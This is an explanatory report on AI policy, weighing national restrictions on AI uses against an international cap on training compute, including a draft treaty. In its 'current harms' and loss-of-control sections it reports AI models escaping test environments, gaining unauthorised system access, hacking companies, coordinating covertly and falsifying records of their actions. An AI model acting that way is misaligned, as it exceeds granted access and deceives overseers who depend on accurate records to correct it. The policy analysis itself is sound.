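# National restrictions on AI use or international limits on training compute: how the choice is argued and how campaigns shape it

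## What each instrument restricts and who imposes it

Governments have two main instruments for limiting the harm done by artificial intelligence (AI). A government can restrict what people do with AI inside its own borders, or it can agree with other governments to limit the computing power that companies use to train new systems. Some people instead favour national rules for the companies that build the most capable models, such as duties to test them and report accidents.

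### From the chip to the user

The AI systems in question are mostly neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than on rules that someone has written out. A developer adjusts these numbers by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network, which takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". The developer can then run many copies of the finished model at once. In their legal primer *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count seven kinds of actor involved, from chip makers to end users, and a government can exert some control over each of them.

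Building a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres. Since late 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though the policy keeps changing, and by March 2026 the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, sell its H200 there. A government can also require the owners of large chip clusters to report them, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did until Trump rescinded it. Most developers rent their computing from a few cloud companies, so a government can instead require those companies to check who their customers are. Cloud companies can cut off a customer at once, whereas a restriction on chip sales takes time to have an effect.

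A training run is the computation that produces a model. A government can regulate the data that goes into it. Illinois requires consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans, and the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete entire models after serious misuse of data. A government can also regulate the scale of the run by requiring a licence above a certain size or banning large runs. Curl and Rozenshtein classify such licensing as speculative.

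Post-training is further training of an existing model to change what it can do or how it behaves. It usually costs far less than the original run, and it can turn a general model into a specialised and sometimes illegal one. The British government's factsheet on child abuse material in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to produce such images. The offence applies to the model itself, whatever its owner later does with it. It had not yet taken effect in late July 2026, when *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) was still labelled "prospective".

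The next stage is release, when a developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights so that anyone can download and run it, which makes it an open-weight model. Publication is hard to undo. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a treaty on AI training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but think governments can still prevent large modifications. National rules on developers mostly apply around this stage. In California, for instance, the attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own safety framework.

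The last stage is use, where American states have imposed many restrictions. Nearly all states prohibit nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or video of real people. More than half regulate deceptive AI-generated material in election campaigns. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots, and several cities have barred their police from using facial recognition.

Rules that apply closer to the chip are less selective. An export control on chips restricts medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons design, because all three use the same chips. A rule on use can target one application and leave the rest alone, but enforcing it requires monitoring particular firms and people, which is difficult at scale.

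### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Restrictions on AI use and limits on training compute can each be national or international. Each of these four combinations has a real example, though only one is law.

| | One state acts alone | Many states act together |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricts a use** | British offence of making or supplying "nudification" tools, in force since June 2026 | UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, with no rules agreed |
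| **Restricts compute** | US bill to halt data-centre construction, introduced in March 2026 | Draft treaty capping the size of training runs, written by researchers in 2025 |

The British offence is a use restriction because it applies to tools for a particular purpose, regardless of how much compute went into the underlying model or which company trained it. Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), anyone who makes or supplies a tool for fabricating intimate images of a person faces up to three years in prison, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without that person's consent. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service.

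Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. The U.S. Senate bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. It would not restrict applications, unlike the nudification law, which restricts an application but not compute. The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

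The closest many states have come to jointly restricting AI use concerns weapons that can kill without human control. Countries meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported no commitment to binding rules. The treaty on compute is only a proposal, and Scher and his colleagues, who proposed it, say the political will for it does not yet exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

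The two columns of the table overlap. Each party to the draft treaty would have to prohibit oversized training runs in its own jurisdiction, so an international limit would still operate through national law. The treaty would add a promise to the other parties and some means for them to check that it is kept. Chip export controls also fall partly in both columns, since one state imposes them and they affect developers in another.

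Some proposals do not fit either row. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes its target as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. A single country would impose all this, but the bill restricts a level of ability rather than an application or a quantity of compute. It is hard to know in advance which training run will reach that level. Scher and his colleagues face the same problem. They would prefer to limit what a trained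 system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit compute instead.

### What a limit on training compute amounts to

Limits on training compute are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, however long it takes.

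The draft treaty has two main levels. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The lower figure is a compute threshold, which triggers a duty. The higher one is a compute cap, which prohibits. Scher and his colleagues remark that 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need around a week to reach 10²² FLOP, and the arithmetic is short. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at the precision they use for counting, so

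16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days.

The cap is a hundred times higher, so the same 16 chips would need about 731 days, or two years, to reach it. With 1,600 chips, a developer could reach it in 7.3 days. Those chips would cost about $50 million at the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. These times assume that every chip runs continuously at full speed, and they would double at half speed.

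The figure is 16 chips because that is the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Exceeding the cap on a single cluster of that size would take two years of continuous running. Post-training has a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP, or about 73 days on the same machines, because a developer could otherwise keep improving an existing model.

The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The draft would therefore stop new training at a scale that developers had already reached. Other rules set much higher thresholds. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, mentions one of 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s two centuries.

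### Why regulators are drawn to compute

The argument for regulating AI through its hardware comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the finished model are information, which people can easily copy and share and governments struggle to take back. Compute is physical, and four of its properties form the basis of the paper's argument.

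Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, drawing large amounts of power, and outsiders can spot some of the buildings on satellite images. It is excludable because a government can keep chips from someone, and a chip fully used by one customer can't serve another at the same time. It is quantifiable because the number of operations a chip can perform per second can be measured. Its supply is also concentrated in very few companies. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use. This concentration gives the other three properties much of their practical value, because a regulator has only a few firms to deal with.

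Several of the nineteen people who wrote the 2024 paper were OpenAI employees, and Heim and his co-authors call suspicion of the result "healthy" for that reason. They acknowledge that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for any given ability, which makes dangerous work easier to hide. Some powerful specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took less than 10²³ operations, so 16 H100s could have trained it in about ten weeks. A cap low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Heim and his colleagues conclude that compute rules suit risks from a small number of very compute-hungry models, and that penalties after the event are probably the right answer to many harms from misuse. So they made the case for governing compute without offering it as a replacement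 for restrictions on use.

### What counts as a current harm

Much of the argument over which instrument to take up first concerns "current harms", the damage AI is already doing or visibly threatens. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms legislators deal with into six groups: false or misleading content, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, job losses and inequality, threats to security, and psychological harm. They leave out environmental damage and copyright because those harms arise from building AI, and their subject is harm from using it. Campaigners define current harms more broadly. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez grouped the construction of data centres with surveillance by the immigration agency ICE and sexual deepfakes of women and children.

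It is disputable which harms count as "current". Nearly everyone lists job loss as one, though much of the concern is about future employment. Loss of control over AI systems is usually counted as a future danger, but small cases have already happened. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test set-up gave it internet access. Sanders's office cited these incidents as a reason for the superintelligence ban, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

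All of these were intrusions into computer systems, far short of the disempowerment of humanity that the bill is meant to prevent. Those who reserve the label for deepfakes and lost jobs can fairly argue that this catastrophe is still only predicted. But used that way, the label separates ordinary harms from catastrophic ones and has little to do with when they happen.

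## The case for restricting uses within each state

People who want governments to regulate AI use argue that harm usually occurs when somebody uses a model. Intrusions during testing, like those disclosed in July 2026, are an exception. They think the law should deal with the fabricated photograph, the biased loan decision or the fraudulent phone call, and leave the training of models alone. Ball (2025), writing with a co-author for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the choice between regulating models and regulating uses a key debate in policy on the most capable AI. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argued in *Fortune* that rules should follow what a system does in practice, rather than its intrinsic capability or what its developers imagine it can do (Stoica, 2026).

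The same model can also serve good and bad ends. A system that writes a convincing message from a bank can help a criminal impersonate the bank or help the bank train its staff to spot impostors, and the developer cannot know in advance which it will be. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compared the developer of a model to the maker of a web browser or a calculator, who cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He predicted that if the law held makers of general tools liable, only big companies with large legal departments would build them. He wanted rules for high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

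Courts and regulators also have long experience of judging conduct. The venture capital firm a16z compares AI to a hammer, arguing that a killer is guilty of murder whatever the weapon and that no legislature has written a code for making hammers. The firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain from light rules on development. The analogy is also weaker than it seems, since governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines. But a16z is right that a fraud statute already covers fraud committed with AI. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which Congress passed before algorithms were common in medicine and which still applies to AI tools that handle patients' data.

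In the United States, however, courts can strike down restrictions on use because they often restrict speech. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could deter parody and satire. A legislature has to define each forbidden use narrowly, which takes careful drafting.

Finally, a state can restrict a use without waiting for other states. Stoica warns that if regulation significantly slows innovation in the United States while other countries move faster, leadership will shift and the world will be no safer. A restriction on use largely avoids this problem because it applies where a product is sold or used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a foreign competitor gains no advantage there by training its models elsewhere.

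### Duties scaled to risk, enforced by intermediaries

Restrictions on use are hard to enforce at scale. To manage this, an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE, proposes duties that increase with the risk of the use. Much of the enforcement would happen at the businesses that connect an application to its customers: app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers.

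Each of these businesses can do something that a regulator would find slow or impossible. An app store can remove a program for all its users at once. A cloud company can cut off a service as quickly as it can cut off a developer, and a payment company can stop the service from collecting money. An insurer can charge a hospital more, or refuse to cover it, if the hospital uses an untested diagnostic system. As in the chip industry, the approach is attractive because few firms are involved. But a company that faces penalties for what it lets through has a reason to block lawful products too.

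The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the largest working example of a law that scales duties to risk. It prohibits some practices, imposes heavy requirements on uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and imposes lighter ones on others. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act goes beyond restricting uses, because it also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

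### The EU ban on nudification apps

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the eventual total of non-consensual images in the millions.

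A European Commission spokesperson called the material "clearly illegal", but existing EU rules mostly covered how platforms handled such images. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He decided that legislators should ban the technology behind the images instead of reprimanding platforms. By 20 January the Commission was considering such a ban (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*).

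Legislators could add the ban to a bill already under way, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Parliament added the ban to its negotiating position in March 2026 and reached a provisional deal with the member states on 7 May. It approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal. That is quick for EU legislation, in large part because legislators were hurrying to finish the bill before an August deadline.

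The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Like the British offence, both prohibitions apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

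Liability depends on a person's role. A "provider", who puts the system on the market or into service, breaks the law in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system, which needs no significant technical modification to produce it, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

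A "deployer", who uses the system, is liable only for using it with the purpose of making such material.

A website that charges to undress people in uploaded photographs therefore falls under the ban unless it obtains the consent of the person shown and can prove it. A general image editor can stay on sale if it has working safeguards, such as those the preamble suggests: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. If the editor has no such safeguards, its provider breaks the law, but an advertising agency that uses it to retouch pictures of shoes does not. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the case of a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home is left to national criminal law.

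The drafters defined the forbidden use narrowly. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions, images of people who cannot be identified, virtual clothes-fitting that exposes nothing, or medical simulations made with consent. People may also brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, provided the edit reveals no more of the body and does not alter the sexual activity shown. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for tools built for the purpose, but for other tools the law is closer to a safety requirement. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for much the same in April, urging that the ban apply only to systems without adequate safeguards.

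A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million. Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. A nudification service in that category with yearly sales of €2 million would face a maximum fine of €140,000. Companies like xAI face the heaviest fines and also have the most to lose from exclusion from the European market.

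National authorities enforce the ban together with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office is generally the only enforcer when the same company makes both the model and the product built on it, as xAI does with Grok. National authorities are responsible for enforcement against most small nudification sites, but ComplexDiscovery reports that only eight of the 27 member states had designated their authorities by the June vote.

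The same amendment postponed a much larger set of use restrictions. The requirements for listed high-risk uses, including job screening, credit scoring and biometric identification, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies whose image, audio and text generators were already on the market also got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output.

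The duties on developers of general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, kept their dates. This counts against the claim that regulators find uses easier to regulate than models. A ban on one notorious application took less than a year, but rules for many ordinary uses needed standards for each kind of product and a working authority in every member state. The rules that protect job applicants from faulty hiring software will now apply 16 months later than planned. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a human rights organisation, said the package weakened the protection of fundamental rights.

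### California's law on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, sets conditions on companion chatbots, which imitate human company, instead of banning them. According to the technology site Built In, the bill followed the suicides of several teenagers who had used services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026.

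Operators must make clear that the user is talking to an AI and must keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images. They also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to a crisis service. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but offers no guidance on which are suitable. Like the EU ban, the law applies to more than those who build models. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that it binds anyone who makes a covered chatbot available to users.

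The two laws differ most in who enforces them. SB 243 contains no civil penalties, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so 10,000 injured users with one violation each could claim at least $10 million. This suits a state that has no AI regulator, but it relies on victims who know that they have been harmed and can show how. The EU imposes fines but also lets individuals go to court over nudification tools.

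### What a ban leaves in place

The first evidence on the European ban shows how hard it is to remove an application from the internet. On 2 December the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores are often the main route to these apps, as the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* explains, so the Commission was applying pressure at one of the points the *IEEE Spectrum* article recommends. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still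 online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law whose official guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. But websites do not depend on app stores, and authorities have little power over services hosted abroad.

Someone with a good graphics card can also avoid websites by downloading an open-weight image model, removing its safeguards and running it at home, where no intermediary sees what it produces. The EU text makes some allowance for open publication. A provider is not liable for results that require significant technical modification, and the corrective steps it must take depend on how it released the system. AlgorithmWatch had warned that a broader ban could damage open-source AI.

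Advocates reply that convenience matters a great deal. People have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue, and few of them would have installed and modified a model themselves. Philipp Hacker, a German professor of digital law, told the same outlet that the ban would make such content harder to create and at least force large companies to think more about protective measures. The reply is convincing for this harm because the damage grows with the number of people who take part, so a ban that deters most of them prevents most of the damage. It would be much weaker for a harm that one determined person could inflict on thousands.

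A ban on an application also leaves the underlying ability intact. The EU regulation does this on purpose. Its preamble states that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. Advocates see this as a merit, because the same image-editing ability supports virtual clothes-fitting and medical simulation, and removing it would hurt lawful users. They still need to explain how to handle abilities whose misuse could do far more harm than a fake photograph, such as finding flaws in software or helping to make a pathogen.

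The most developed answer is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, and argue that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which in practice means strengthening the targets of an attack and leaving people free to build the tools.

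Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers emerge too unpredictably for ordinary policy. They concede that misuse is a separate matter from jobs, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

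Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from computer security. After worms began to spread through the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and improved the way they distributed fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find vulnerabilities far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders gained from them because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. To guard against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. They admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

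They set a high bar for what they call extraordinary intervention, which tends to be precautionary, to burden people who did not cause the harm, and to bypass normal government processes. The nudification ban burdens toolmakers, but it followed a demonstrated harm and went through an elected parliament. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss each other's work, likewise concludes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. They object instead to controls on who may build or release a model. They argue that to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and would need more power with each new technology.

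The weakness of resilience, the alternative that Kapoor and Narayanan propose, is that governments have done little to build it, as both acknowledge. It requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas an executive order against a few companies is quick. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt the American federal government's competence at the slower work.

They also disagree with Sastry and colleagues about chips. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. They regard American controls on chip exports as a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, since publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. That gap shows how quickly followers catch up with a leader who keeps moving, so it is a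 weaker argument against a worldwide cap on training, which would hold back the leader too. They warn that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undermine any controls that depended on scarcity, and that a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. This warning applies fully to a worldwide cap.

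## The case for an international limit on training compute

Kapoor and Narayanan describe resilience as depending on a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Supporters of an international limit on training compute think superintelligence could do harm from which nobody recovers. Many of them would rather adapt to most new technologies than ban them. Scher and colleagues write that bans are "not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but they make an exception for superintelligence.

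### From loss of control to a worldwide cap

The argument starts from the fact that engineers do not write a network's behaviour by hand, and cannot read a model's aims in its parameters or write an aim into them. They can only reward the behaviour they want and test the result, and models still lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. If the same methods produced a system that could outplan humanity, it could also stop people from correcting it. It might then cause human extinction deliberately, to prevent rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

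The break-in at Hugging Face lends this some support. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) found one another after their escape. They planned the attack on a message board they had made and found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. This falls far short of overpowering a government, and no experiment on today's models can settle what a far more capable model would do.

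Advocates therefore rely on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and his colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The respondents were guessing about an unprecedented event, but Scher and his colleagues argue that no other industry would be allowed to run even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.

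Restrictions on use work by threatening people with punishment, so they fail if no person controls the system. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is a tool under human control, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. The law would then have no user to fine or imprison. Miotti's article appeared in June in the online magazine Persuasion.

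Scher and his colleagues also consider a less extreme case, in which a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Governments would then have to police every computer that ran it as well as those that trained new models. They doubt that better defences would be enough. They expect advanced AI to bring at least one technology that is cheap to use in an attack and almost impossible to defend against, perhaps a biological weapon.

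Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject model tests as the main trigger for restrictions because testers cannot find a danger that nobody has thought to look for. Tests also require a model that already exists and could be stolen, whereas a developer knows the approximate size of a training run before starting it. Al Ramiah and her colleagues admit that size is only an indirect measure of risk, but regulators can at least calculate it.

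Finally, a developer can generally get round a local ban by moving, as Anthony Aguirre points out in Chapter 8 of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Foreign rivals matter as much as firms that move. Scher and his colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else free, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

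Most of the dispute is about loss of control. Few people claim that they can forecast a model's abilities exactly, or that AI research cannot cross borders. But people who think superintelligence is far off, or that its makers could control it, have little reason to accept a remedy as intrusive as the one that follows.

### The draft agreement, article by article

Scher and his colleagues describe the numbers in their fifteen-article draft as best guesses that need more study. In Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from building it. Each party also promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires less of its nuclear powers, which promise only not to help others get the bomb.

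Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that safely, so the article presumes that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and in practice the FLOP limits determine what is legal.

Article III gives most of the power to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so either country can block a decision. A technical body runs the agreement day to day, and its director can change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states can join the agreement, but under Article XIV only the council can adopt amendments. This arrangement reflects which countries lead in AI, and it would be hard to persuade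 governments in Delhi or Brussels to accept it.

Article IV caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, so Scher and his colleagues set the cap slightly below the scale of strong models in 2025. A lower cap on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, covers all further training of models that existed before the agreement.

A developer needs permission for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It must hand over its training code, give access to its data and estimate the compute it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Under Article XIII it can also test the finished model. Runs in this range let regulators see how much ability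 a given amount of compute produces, so that they can adjust the caps. Regulators can also make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

An outsider cannot tell from a finished model how much compute was used to train it, so the draft also controls the chips. Article V covers every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each country must move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and quantity. It must update the register every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

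A register of existing chips would soon be out of date, so Article VI requires new chips to be tracked from the factory to the data centre. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Sales to countries outside the agreement are refused by default, which also gives those countries a reason to join. The rules for chip-making machines are stricter, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

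The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, so Article VII places inspectors, cameras and power meters in the declared facilities to check which they are doing. Operators must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. Whether these checks would work is a separate technical question.

Article VII also rests on an assumption that now looks doubtful. In August 2025 Scher and his colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If they could, the group warned, governments would have to control the running of models too, which would be more invasive. By 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the software Anthropic uses to build its next models, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Writing code to order is not the same as directing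 research, but an agreement signed now would probably need rules for running models, which the draft leaves largely undeveloped.

A cap on compute limits only one source of progress, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Article VIII therefore restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper or more capable, ways to train across scattered small clusters, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal.

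Article IX requires each country to set up an agency that penalises violations, and it allows interviews with researchers and auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and his colleagues think this is feasible because few people are involved. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. They cite as a model a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

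They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Such restrictions would also face legal trouble in the United States. The nearest American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the law violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled this.

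Article X of the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. It also creates challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so as long as the council has only its two founding members, the United States and China, either could veto any inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates by relying on each country's spies and satellites, which the other parties promise not to obstruct.

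Under Article XI, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII also authorises "protective actions" against members and non-members, including cyber-sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be proportionate and normally a last resort, and the attacker must publicly state the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate.

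Scher and his colleagues include force as a means of enforcement because if anyone built superintelligence even once, it could not be undone. They point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and to the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China do. Neither seems likely to accept an attack on its own data centres as lawful enforcement, so the threat would mostly work against weaker states.

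A country may withdraw under Article XV after twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The condition is this strict because North Korea tested a bomb after leaving the NPT. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and his colleagues think a halt might last decades. They would lift it only when, for instance, researchers had spent many years successfully solving problems in controlling AI.

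Such a system would track researchers and chips and put two governments in charge of both. Scher and his colleagues accept that a government could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their argument holds only if superintelligence is likely.

### How high to set the cap

Other proposals put the cap much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international limits on AI. The four that name figures are the two by Scher's and Al Ramiah's groups, Aguirre's essay, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues.

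| Proposal | Total compute: ban above | Total compute: licence or monitoring above | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
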